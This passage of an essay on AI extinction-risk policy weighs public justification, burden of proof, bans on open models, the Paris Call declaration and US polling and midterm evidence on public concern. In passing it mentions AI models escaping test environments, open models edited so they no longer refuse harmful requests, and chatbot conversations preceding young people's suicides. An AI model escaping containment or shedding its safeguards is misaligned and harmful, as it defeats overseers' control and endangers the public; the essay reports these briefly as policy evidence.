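2. Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction rest on beliefs that reasonable citizens can reject.
3. A government therefore may not restrict people because of those estimates.

Philosophers call the requirement in step 1 *public justification*. Its best-known source is John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993). Rawls observed that free people who think carefully still end up with different religions and moral outlooks, because the evidence is complex and they weigh it differently. If the government forces some of them to live by a doctrine they reasonably reject, it fails to treat them as equals. For example, a government could close shops on Sundays to give workers a day off, a reason believers and atheists can both weigh, but it should not do so on the grounds that God commands rest.

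Rawls applied this to factual claims as well as moral ones. On fundamental political questions, he wanted citizens to rely on common sense and uncontroversial scientific conclusions. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's position, since the probability of extinction is highly controversial.

Some later philosophers made the requirement stricter. Gerald Gaus started from a presumption of liberty, under which only people who want to interfere with others must justify doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar view of the burden of proof. They would examine low estimates of extinction risk as severely as high ones only if somebody used the low ones to argue for restrictions.

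They think explanation matters more when a measure imposes a heavy burden, and more still when some people bear much more of that burden than others. For lower-stakes measures, such as preparing for economic disruption, they think it is less important for a forecast to satisfy every reasonable person. They also accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers.

### How far public justification reaches

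Rawls limited the requirement of public reason to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, such as voting rights and religious freedom. He said that pollution control and much tax law usually fall outside it, though he thought it desirable to settle those questions by public reasons too. A licence for AI developers looks more like pollution control than like a limit on worship. A ban on publishing models is harder to classify because it may also restrict free expression.

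Governments often restrict people on the basis of disputed predictions. A fishing quota can keep a boat in port even when its owner and some biologists think there are plenty of fish. If any reasonable disagreement about the facts made a law illegitimate, few regulations would be legitimate.

Jonathan Quong, another philosopher in Rawls's tradition, offers a way to avoid that result. He distinguishes disagreements between people who share no relevant premises, such as an atheist and a believer who argues from scripture, from those between people who share premises but reach different conclusions. Only the first kind makes it illegitimate for the state to take a side. Much of the dispute about AI seems to be of the second kind. The podcast guests whom Koçak and colleagues studied rarely differed over values and disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. On Quong's view, a government could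 then act on its best judgment, as it does with fish.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the two sides don't share a standard of evidence either. Fisheries biologists agree on how to count fish, but people who worry about AI trust long theoretical arguments that sceptics barely accept as evidence. The reply has some force against laws that depend on such arguments, but much less against laws that respond to recorded incidents.

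### A credible danger without an agreed number

A law need not depend on any particular estimate of the risk, and reasonable people can reject both Hubinger's 10% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. Suppose three engineers find a crack in a railway bridge and put the chance that it will collapse under the next train at 1%, 10% and 40%. A passenger could dismiss all three figures as guesses and still agree that the train should wait until someone has examined the crack. Watney makes a similar point about rapid AI progress in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, noting that people buy fire extinguishers without expecting their houses to burn down.

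The passenger accepts only that the risk is above some low level. Measures that burden people little, such as congressional hearings, have such a low break-even probability that a citizen can't dismiss the danger as too small to justify them just by saying that nobody knows the odds. To justify a halt, the government has to defend the claim that the risk is above a much higher level, which many more people can reasonably deny.

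The weak point is the word "credible", because a sceptic can reply that AI extinction is no more credible than an alien landing. Supporters then need evidence that people can accept without believing in superintelligence. The escapes from test environments are some evidence for containment rules, but much weaker evidence for a permanent ban.

### Risks that nobody agreed to

A company that builds a dangerous system exposes everyone else to a danger they have not agreed to. The absence of a law therefore needs a defence too, which the legitimacy argument overlooks. Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says the heads of the biggest AI companies understand the dangers. Russell wants governments to slow AI development. If he is right about what the executives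 believe, they can hardly complain that a law to protect other people rests on a belief they reject, although developers who think the danger is imaginary still can.

Philosophers have found it hard to say when people may impose risks on others. A right not to be put at risk without consent would forbid driving, flying and lighting a stove in a block of flats. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), argued that a society may prohibit some risky acts but must compensate the people it puts at a disadvantage. His example is a person with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive and needs another way to get around.

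Sven Ove Hansson suggests a more general test. Everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving can pass this test because most people both cause and face the danger, and nearly everyone benefits from roads. AI fits the test less well. A farmer in Kenya would die in an extinction along with the owners of an American AI laboratory, but she imposes no comparable risk on them and has no vote on their regulation. She might gain a great deal from new medicines, in which case the owners' best defence would be to show that their work benefits her enough to justify the danger.

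Consent can't settle the matter by itself, because nobody could obtain it from eight billion people. Requiring unanimous consent would also block a ban, since patients whom better AI might have helped save have not agreed to wait. Many people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, which favours caution. But a ban stops other people from helping those patients, which goes beyond failing to help them.

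The argument from consent applies only when the danger is credible. A man who believes that his neighbour's wireless router is killing him has not consented to the router, but the state should not confiscate it. When the danger is credible, the argument shows that the state needs a justification for leaving companies alone, as well as for restricting them.

### Who has to prove what

When neither side can prove its case, the side with the burden of proof loses. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden on people who want restrictions. According to Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Russell would place it on developers, who would have to meet it before deploying a product, as governments require with other high-stakes technologies. A drug company, for instance, may not sell a new medicine until it has shown that the medicine is safe and works.

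*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* opens with Carl Sagan's view that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than claims about lesser matters to be taken seriously. He wrote this in an article that made such a prediction, about the climate after a nuclear war. His rule is a good reason to examine these claims closely but a weaker reason to delay precautions, because higher stakes also make it more harmful to ignore a true warning.

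Regulators could never act in time if they had to prove that AI would kill everyone, and developers could never release anything if they had to rule out every conceivable failure. Courts deal with a similar problem by varying the standard of proof. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, a claim for damages usually only has to be more likely true than not, and police can search a house on less evidence than a conviction requires.

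Acting in stages on AI varies the standard in the same way, and Narayanan and Kapoor already accept part of this by allowing lower-stakes measures. Developers should likewise have to show more before a release that could do great harm and that nobody could reverse.

### A duty to disclose and a ban on open models

Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a burdensome restriction is a limit on *open models*, which anyone can download, modify and run. They doubt that governments could persuade the people who benefit from these models to give them up over a speculative risk. The table compares a general ban with a duty on large developers to publish their test results and known hazards.

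| | Duty to disclose | General ban on open models |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | Large developers | Developers, small companies, researchers and users |
| What a citizen has to accept | Officials and customers need to know what a powerful product can do | Open models are dangerous enough to ban, and a ban would keep them from people who would misuse them |
| Can a government defend it without mentioning extinction? | Yes, as it defends safety labels | Only in part, for example as a measure against hackers |
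| What people can undo | The duty, though not the release of a secret | The ban, though not the release of a model |

A developer who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense can accept a duty to disclose for the same reasons that apply to cars and medicines. They might still object to publishing details that would help hackers, which is a reason to give some documents only to officials.

The general ban fails the same test if it rests mainly on extinction estimates. A small company that builds on free models could lose its business, and reasonable people can deny both that the danger is large enough to justify the ban and that the ban would work. If other countries kept releasing models, for example, people could download those instead.

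A temporary hold on one model is easier to justify. Suppose tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and the government delays its release until the developer fixes the problem. The government can justify the delay by the test result and the goal of preventing mass murder, which every reasonable citizen accepts. The developer can still release the model later, whereas nobody could recall it once people had copies. If the hold lasted a long time, Nozick's principle suggests compensating the people who lose by it, perhaps by giving researchers supervised access to the model.

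### Agreement for different reasons

A government can avoid much of the dispute by choosing measures that people support for their own reasons. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, uses the term *incompletely theorized agreements* for cases where people agree on a law but not on why it is right. For example, people may all want to protect endangered species, whether they feel a duty to nature, care about stable ecosystems, or hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine.

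Sunstein gives the example of the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted the sentences that would best deter crime, but nobody had the evidence to set them in detail. The commission put both theories aside and started from the average sentences that judges had given in the past.

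Sunstein mainly studies people who disagree about principles but agree on particular cases, while Rawls was more interested in how people who disagree about cases can agree on abstract principles. Agreement on cases has the advantage that the losers "lose a decision, but not the world", because nobody has officially rejected their deepest beliefs. People can also change the rule later without revising a grand theory.

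Scholars of AI policy have applied the idea of agreeing on a policy for different reasons to their own field, which they describe as divided between people who worry about AI's current harms and people who worry about more advanced systems. They think such agreements are suitable when people can't resolve a dispute soon but the problem can't wait. Both groups might support limits on publishing research that is easy to misuse, one because it fears disinformation and the other because it fears what later systems could do. Whistleblower protection is another candidate, because people could want it for either of two reasons without estimating the probability of extinction. One is the companies' behavior, which Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, suggests is a reason for Congress to act. The other is private companies' power over the future, which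 Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* objects to "whether or not" AI causes extinction.

The legitimacy argument rules out restrictions whose only support is a contested estimate of extinction risk, so it doesn't rule out a law that has enough other support. Gaus's strict version of the argument can also allow such a law, because it lets citizens accept the same law for different reasons.

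Agreement doesn't make a law good, however. Sunstein gives the example of a rule that nobody under twenty may work, which would be unjust even if everyone understood it the same way. He also warns that the commission's averages may have carried over earlier judges' prejudices. The scholars who applied the idea to AI add that an agreement may break down unexpectedly because the parties never worked out its limits. The parties may also agree on a vague principle, such as responsible development, when a useful agreement would cover something definite, such as a certificate that requires particular tests. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) also notes that vague agreements can hide large disagreements about particular cases.

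### What the Paris Call agreed

On 9 November 2026 France's president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call, a declaration on the safety of advanced AI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries as signatories, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

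The declaration mentions misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control, so people with quite different fears could support it. It never mentions extinction and gives no probabilities. It binds its supporters more firmly on some subjects than on others.

| Subject | Who | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, limitations and known risks of models | Developers | "Commit to disclose" |
| Ways to shut a model down, including during training | Developers | "Commit to implement" |
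| Independent evaluation | Developers | Support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Removal of a model's safeguards | Developers | "Acknowledge the risk" |
| Responsibility for large-scale damage | Policymakers | "Recognize the need" for clear laws |
| A new mechanism for sharing reports of incidents | Everyone | Explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |

This pattern matches the comparison of the two laws. The developers promised disclosure, which burdens them relatively little. Someone can download an open model and edit it so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, but the developers only acknowledged this danger and the importance of addressing it while keeping the benefits of open models. The signatories included both Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and Anthropic, which keeps its leading models closed. A ban on open models would have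 hurt Hugging Face far more than Anthropic, which may be why the text goes no further.

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) distinguishes agreements on abstract formulas from agreements on particular practices. The Paris Call contains both. Its provisions on shutdown mechanisms and confidential channels for whistleblowers are fairly specific. The promise of "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" is less demanding than it sounds, because it refers to standards that national authorities establish or recognise and so requires little where they have none. The declaration contains no deadlines, and Stanciuc reports that it sets no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says it is too weak to be effective.

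The Paris Call also avoids the problem of legitimacy, because it binds only those who chose to sign. A state would have to justify a law to companies that refused as well. The declaration is therefore good evidence that people with different fears can agree on disclosure, but little evidence of whether they could agree on a restriction that some of them strongly oppose.

### Who defines the danger

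Narayanan and Kapoor complain that the public can't check the experts' estimates. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) add that the experts are an unrepresentative group whose values affect what counts as a risk. Cremer and Kemp trace the study of existential risk to a set of beliefs they call the techno-utopian approach. These beliefs are that future people could live far better lives as enhanced or digital beings, that the best future contains as much well-being as possible, and that protecting this future is an overwhelming duty.

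Under Bostrom's original definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it fails to reach technological maturity. A society that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major new technology would therefore count as a catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would. Cremer and Kemp think most people would find this strange. They note that fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also describe existential risk research as concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, with much of its money coming from billionaires.

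Cremer and Kemp dispute the claim that scholars of existential risk only propose ideas while governments decide. They argue that these scholars seek influence and have it, citing references to the scholars' work by a British prime minister and in a report by the UN secretary-general. Cremer and Kemp also fear that governments will use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers, which often outlast the emergency. In the United States, for example, the danger of nuclear war helped leave the decision to launch nuclear weapons to one person.

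This objection doesn't support leaving AI unrestricted. Cremer and Kemp criticise the field for rarely considering how to stop a dangerous technology, and for preferring research on safe AI to a moratorium. Their complaint applies at least as much to a few companies deciding for everyone. They want policies to reduce existential risk to go through citizens' assemblies and wait for approval from ordinary people, who will bear the risk. They also cite evidence that citizens are often more cautious than their governments.

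The best reply to Cremer and Kemp starts from their own concession that most people probably agree extinction is worth avoiding. Their criticism is strongest against the other half of the definition of existential risk, the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, because people have to decide which prospects matter. Lawmakers can avoid most of that dispute by writing laws about deaths and loss of control, as California did in SB 53. Cremer and Kemp similarly recommend that researchers study what could kill everyone separately from which futures are best.

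They also admit that being unrepresentative doesn't make a group wrong. There is some evidence that the worry extends beyond specialists. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people in Britain to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, without suggesting any. It estimates that 9% of adults would name AI, about as many as would name natural disasters. However, most people named neither, and some may have heard of the danger from the experts.

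Cremer and Kemp expect wider participation to improve judgment as well as fairness. They rely partly on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem-solvers outperforms a group of individually better ones. But that model assumes that everyone recognises a better answer when they see it. In the dispute over extinction, nobody can check the answers, so the result gives little reason to expect an assembly to estimate the danger well. An assembly is better placed to decide how much danger its members will accept in return for AI's benefits, though an American assembly could accept the risk only for Americans.

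## Whether public concern can and should drive action

A citizens' assembly takes months to organise, but pollsters have already asked people about AI many times. Their results suggest a way for a government to act without settling the dispute over probability:

1. Most citizens are worried about AI and want safeguards.
2. In a democracy, representatives should respond to what most citizens want.
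3. Representatives should therefore require safeguards, whether or not experts agree on the chance of extinction.

Officials can check how many people are worried about AI, but they can't check a p(doom). However, "worried about AI" covers many different fears, and people often support a measure in a poll without caring much whether it passes. The claim that public concern should drive action also needs a defence, since a frightened majority can be wrong.

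### How many people fear extinction

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published three weeks after Coxon resigned, found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in a Politico poll from the same month, about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

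Other pollsters have found much less fear. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a survey for The Argument, an American magazine, that asked voters whether extinction was likely. YouGov, a polling company, asked about technology in general.

| Poll | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
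| Politico, September 2026, in Landymore | Over 2,000 US adults | At least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About 67% |
| YouGov | Americans | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026, in Jain | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |

Some of the gap may come from timing, since The Argument's poll came before the September statements. But the wording of the questions matters a great deal, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned and tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely. Rethink Priorities got an even lower figure, 9%, in Britain with a question that didn't mention AI.

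Most Americans therefore seem to worry that AI could threaten humanity. The polls don't show that most expect it to, but worry may be enough for the argument above.

### Jobs, privacy and power bills

People who worry about AI often worry about harms other than extinction. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% of adults were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. In YouGov's survey, 84% worried about AI's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, while 41% worried about AI ending the human race.

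Many people worry about AI's effect on jobs, though more for the country than for themselves. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 adults, found that 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed respondents were concerned that it might make their own obsolete. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed a Minnesota truck driver who may share that concern. He imagines self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night.

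In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of respondents opposed building a data centre (a warehouse of computers that run AI) in their community. Given three possible reasons, 72% of the opponents picked electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. None of the reasons concerned the danger of AI itself, so the poll doesn't show how many opponents also hoped to slow the technology down. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults, found less opposition (49%), probably because it let people answer "neither".

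Addressing these fears requires different laws. A rule that makes data centres pay for their own power lines would lower bills but do nothing about loss of control, and a rule that requires testing models for dangerous abilities wouldn't protect a truck driver's job. A member of Congress can't assume that a constituent worried about AI wants either rule.

### Who wants safeguards

Support for AI regulation is broad however pollsters ask about it. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg centre asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports on a Fox News poll that a Democratic and a Republican firm ran together. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research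 organisation at the University of Chicago.

Two advocacy groups have also published polls. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

| Poll | Who answered | What they said | Share |
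|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 1,330 adults | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% |
| Fox News, May 2026, in Balara | 1,002 registered voters | Federal action on AI regulation is extremely or very urgent | 77% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026, in Labow | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | US adults | Companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows AI | 86% |
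| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Prefer mandatory standards to no regulation | 78% |
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Nobody should build superhuman AI, or only once it is proven safe | 64% |

The advocacy polls have some obvious weaknesses. The AI Policy Institute recruited people who had signed up to take online surveys, whereas AP-NORC draws its panel from a random sample of households. The institute's most striking figure, 86% in favour of a guaranteed off switch, came from asking people whether they agreed with a statement, and respondents tend to agree with statements put to them. Bryson Gillette first told respondents, in a description of superhuman AI, that many researchers believe the technology could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that critics warn of "extreme risks".

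People can also support competing policies. In Bryson Gillette's poll, nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, so more than a third of respondents must have supported both. They could want a pause first and regulation afterwards, but the results don't show which they would choose if they could have only one.

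Even so, the independent polls support the same conclusion as the advocates' polls. Most Republicans agree with it, though by smaller majorities than Democrats. AP-NORC found that 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, and Annenberg found that 53% and 77% thought the government had done too little. The first step of the argument is sound if "safeguards" means some kind of regulation.

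### Belief without priority

The Argument's survey also asked voters for their two most important issues. Only 6% named AI, though 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. About 2% of voters both named AI and thought it was likely to cause extinction.

Political scientists use *salience* to mean the weight an issue carries when people vote or act. A person who ranks AI tenth may sincerely support safety standards, but won't change parties over them. AI's salience was low in other countries as well. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, in which respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

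It is odd to expect the end of humanity and care more about grocery prices. Some people may have ticked "likely" without thinking much about it. Others may believe it but think their vote couldn't help. Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, suggests that people see a danger as theoretical until it appears in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. Jain compares AI to abortion. Polls before 2022 didn't show how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans, because many voters reacted only after it happened.

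If that is right, concern about extinction may become politically powerful only after a disaster. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, worried that it would take a crisis to make the issue more important to voters. Irving's objection to waiting for experts to agree therefore also applies to waiting for voters.

### How far policy follows opinion

Politicians often ignore large majorities. In 2013, polls found that about nine in ten Americans wanted background checks for all gun buyers. A Senate proposal to extend the checks won 54 votes and failed because it needed 60.

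Broader research on whether policy follows public opinion is mixed. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro studied American opinion and policy from 1935 to 1979. When a change in opinion was followed by a change in policy, the two moved in the same direction about two thirds of the time. Martin Gilens and Page later examined 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002. Even when about 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. After accounting for the views of wealthy people and organised groups, they concluded that average citizens had almost no independent influence.

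Critics reply that middle-income and wealthy Americans agree on most issues, so it is hard to tell whose views shaped policy. They may differ on AI, since Trippenbach and colleagues found that optimism about it was concentrated among men and better-off people. If Gilens and Page are right, that makes 86% support for safety standards a weaker predictor of a law than it seems.

Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion with state laws on 39 policies and found that the laws matched the majority's view only about half the time, though more often on issues that got more attention. Companies have an advantage on obscure issues because their lobbyists follow every clause of a bill and voters don't. Representatives sometimes act before an issue gets much attention because they expect an opponent to use the issue against them later. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 74% of voters expected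 AI to become a more important political issue, which gives a cautious legislator some reason to prepare.

### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November, after a campaign in which both parties talked about AI. Analysts disagree about how much AI contributed to the result. Hashim (2026) writes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI didn't decide people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victories at least partly to Democrats' use of voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

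An NBC exit poll seems to favour the second view. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56% of voters told NBC that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Five months earlier, only 6% had put AI in their top two issues. AI was in the news much more by the exit poll, but the questions also differ, since voters can call many issues a major factor but name only two as top issues. NBC also combined AI with data centres, so someone angry about an electricity bill might have said yes.

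Polls taken before the election suggest that the September warnings did little to raise support for the Democrats. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put the party's lead in the race for the House at 12 points on 29 September, compared with 11 points in a poll released on 10 September, two days after Coxon's posts. Voters in the later poll preferred the Democrats to the Republicans on AI by 42% to 29%, but the Democrats' lead on health care was almost twice as large. When AP-NORC let people say they trusted neither party on AI, 39% did so, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans.

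Campaign groups treated the election as a test of AI's political importance. Gage counts $72.3 million spent by AI-focused super PACs, which can legally spend unlimited sums on elections if they work independently of candidates. The Leading the Future network, funded by technology investors and OpenAI's president, opposed strict regulation. The Public First network, funded largely by Anthropic and its staff, supported safety rules and backed candidates from both parties.

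Party seems to explain these results much better than AI does. The Democrats backed by Public First won, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. If support for AI safety had decided these races, it should have helped the Republicans too. In Florida's 25th district, a Democrat backed by the industry network beat a Republican backed by the safety network. Other groups set out to defeat 11 candidates they considered too close to the AI industry. All 11 lost, but as Gage points out, most were Republicans in a year when Republicans were losing across the country.

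The local ballot measures are better evidence, because people voted on a single issue without a candidate or party attached. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 measures across ten states. AI was salient enough to decide those votes, but the measures were about buildings, and the main complaints about them concern electricity and water.

The election could still give many voters the stronger AI laws they told pollsters they wanted, even if few of them voted on that issue. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law with tough safety standards and mandatory testing early in 2027, because the Democrats need fewer Republican votes and members have less reason to fear the industry's money. The president would have to sign it.

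### Whether warnings of extinction mobilise people

Campaigners who want to raise AI's salience have to decide which issues to talk about. Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

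Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues had expected this because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and pay more attention to things they can connect with their own lives. Almost nobody can connect a machine takeover with personal experience. By contrast, Google searches for AI regulation were near zero until August 2025, when news stories described young people who had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots.

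The 1983 film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war in Kansas, seems to count against this explanation because it frightened millions of people about an abstract catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that nuclear war wasn't abstract in 1983. People had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of their own cities.

The test shows which themes people prefer, but not how much effect any of them would have. People had to pick a least compelling message, so a theme could come last even if all four were persuasive. Picking a message is also much easier than writing to a representative. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and thought it was up to them to retrain. The most popular message may therefore not produce the most political action.

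Other evidence suggests that talk of extinction does affect people. Most newcomers at the Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied raised their estimates of the risk, though they had chosen to attend. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading headlines about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This weakens Shendruk's objection that talk of extinction distracts from AI's current harms, at least as far as public opinion goes.

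September 2026 was a much larger test. Coxon and Hubinger's statements about death got the attention of Congress and a huge audience, but they don't seem to have changed people's general view of AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 55% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in late September the figure was 53%. Extinction warnings may affect legislators and journalists more than voters. If so, testing messages on the general public would miss most of the warnings' effect.

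### Reasons to distrust public alarm

Even if public concern can move Congress, it may be a poor guide. People often respond to how bad an outcome would be and give little weight to its probability, a tendency Sunstein calls *probability neglect*. In an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, people said how much they would pay to avoid a 1% or a 99% chance of something unpleasant.

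| What people wanted to avoid | Median payment at a 1% chance | Median payment at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful but harmless electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People paid 18 times as much to avoid the higher probability of losing money as they did to avoid the lower one, but less than one and a half times as much when the outcome was a shock. If extinction affects people as the shock did, a poll might find that 73% are concerned whether they think the chance is 1% or 50%. A legislator couldn't use that figure to decide whether extinction is likely enough to justify an expensive measure.

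Probability neglect can lead to too little caution as well as too much. People who find a risk too remote to think about may ignore it completely. For example, many homeowners in flood zones don't buy insurance. The voters who expect extinction but leave AI out of their top two issues may be making a similar mistake.

Alarm can also reinforce itself through *availability cascades*, which Timur Kuran and Sunstein described in 1999. People judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can think of examples. A vivid story makes the danger seem more likely, so more people talk about it, and examples come to mind even more easily. Some people repeat the claim because they assume that so many others must know something. Others hide their doubts to avoid looking callous. Campaigners who understand this can start a cascade on purpose.

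Kuran and Sunstein's best-known case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built on buried chemical waste. Residents' fears became national news in 1978, the government moved hundreds of families, and Congress passed an expensive law on toxic waste in 1980. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the evidence of harm to health was much weaker than the reaction suggested.

The September debate had some features of a cascade. Journalists repeated Hubinger's figure with the wrong deadline, and people who had never heard the argument for extinction learned that insiders believed it. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups had access to the same evidence, so many people may be taking their view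 from their political allies, which would also fit a cascade.

But a cascade that began with Coxon's posts can't explain most of the concern. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% to 55% between April 2025 and March 2026, then hardly changed. Between those same dates, the share who used AI for research rose from 37% to 51%. People may have come to dislike AI partly through using it, though that would be weak evidence about extinction.

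Kuran and Sunstein want institutions that slow the reaction down, such as expert review and cost-benefit analysis of proposed rules, but they don't conclude that governments should ignore the public. Incident reporting and outside testing could do this for AI, because they let a government respond to concern immediately while it finds out whether the concern is justified.

The writer Michael Lind compares the alarm over AI with Covid-19. The comparison is useful because governments acted fast during the pandemic, on uncertain forecasts and with strong public support. In an April 2020 poll by the health research group KFF, about 80% of Americans said strict stay-at-home orders were worth it. Many American school districts then kept classrooms closed for a year or more, long after schools in Denmark and elsewhere had reopened. Public fear gave governments a reason to act in March 2020, but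 it was a bad guide to how long schools should stay closed.

Covid also supports the other side. Few people in Europe or America were worried in early February 2020, when infections were doubling every few days and early action would have saved the most lives. The pandemic is therefore a better argument for expiry dates and regular reviews than for ignoring public concern. One important difference from AI is that officials could count Covid cases and learn within months how deadly the disease was.

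Some critics suspect companies are stoking fear for gain. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, and complicated rules are easier for large companies to follow than for small ones. In Politico's September poll, 26% of adults thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt.

Alexander replies by citing surveys of AI researchers, most of whom were academics. The worry is also older than the companies. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, but the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about machines that would design better machines, and said their usefulness depended on whether people could keep them under control. The industry also did not act together in the midterms. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to the network that opposed strict rules, while Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the network that supported them.

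Anthropic's donation doesn't rule out a narrower suspicion, that the company favours rules that suit it. Voters don't seem to take companies at their word, since 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The suspicion justifies checking who drafted a bill, but it is a weak reason to dismiss the danger.

### Reasons to listen

Citizens have a claim to be heard, even if they know less than the experts, because they would bear a risk that most never agreed to. A surgeon can judge better than a patient how likely an operation is to fail, but the patient decides whether the likely benefit is worth the risk. Likewise, machine learning experts have no special authority over how much danger Americans should accept in return for new medicines or faster growth.

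Experts' estimates of the risk from AI differ by a factor of a hundred or more, which makes it harder to leave the decision to them. This disagreement is usually raised as an objection to comparing the public with a surgical patient, who can rely on the surgeon's estimate. But a government that ignored the public would have to choose between groups of experts, and their track records from the 2022 tournament give it no basis for choosing. If it did not choose, the AI companies' executives would decide by default, and they have the most to gain from going ahead.

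Grace also argues for involving the public. A law is more likely to last if people understand why it exists. If a small group of officials and laboratory staff agreed on a halt in private, the next administration could drop it and few voters would notice. But public debate can also make the subject partisan. Judging by YouGov's figures, this may already be happening.

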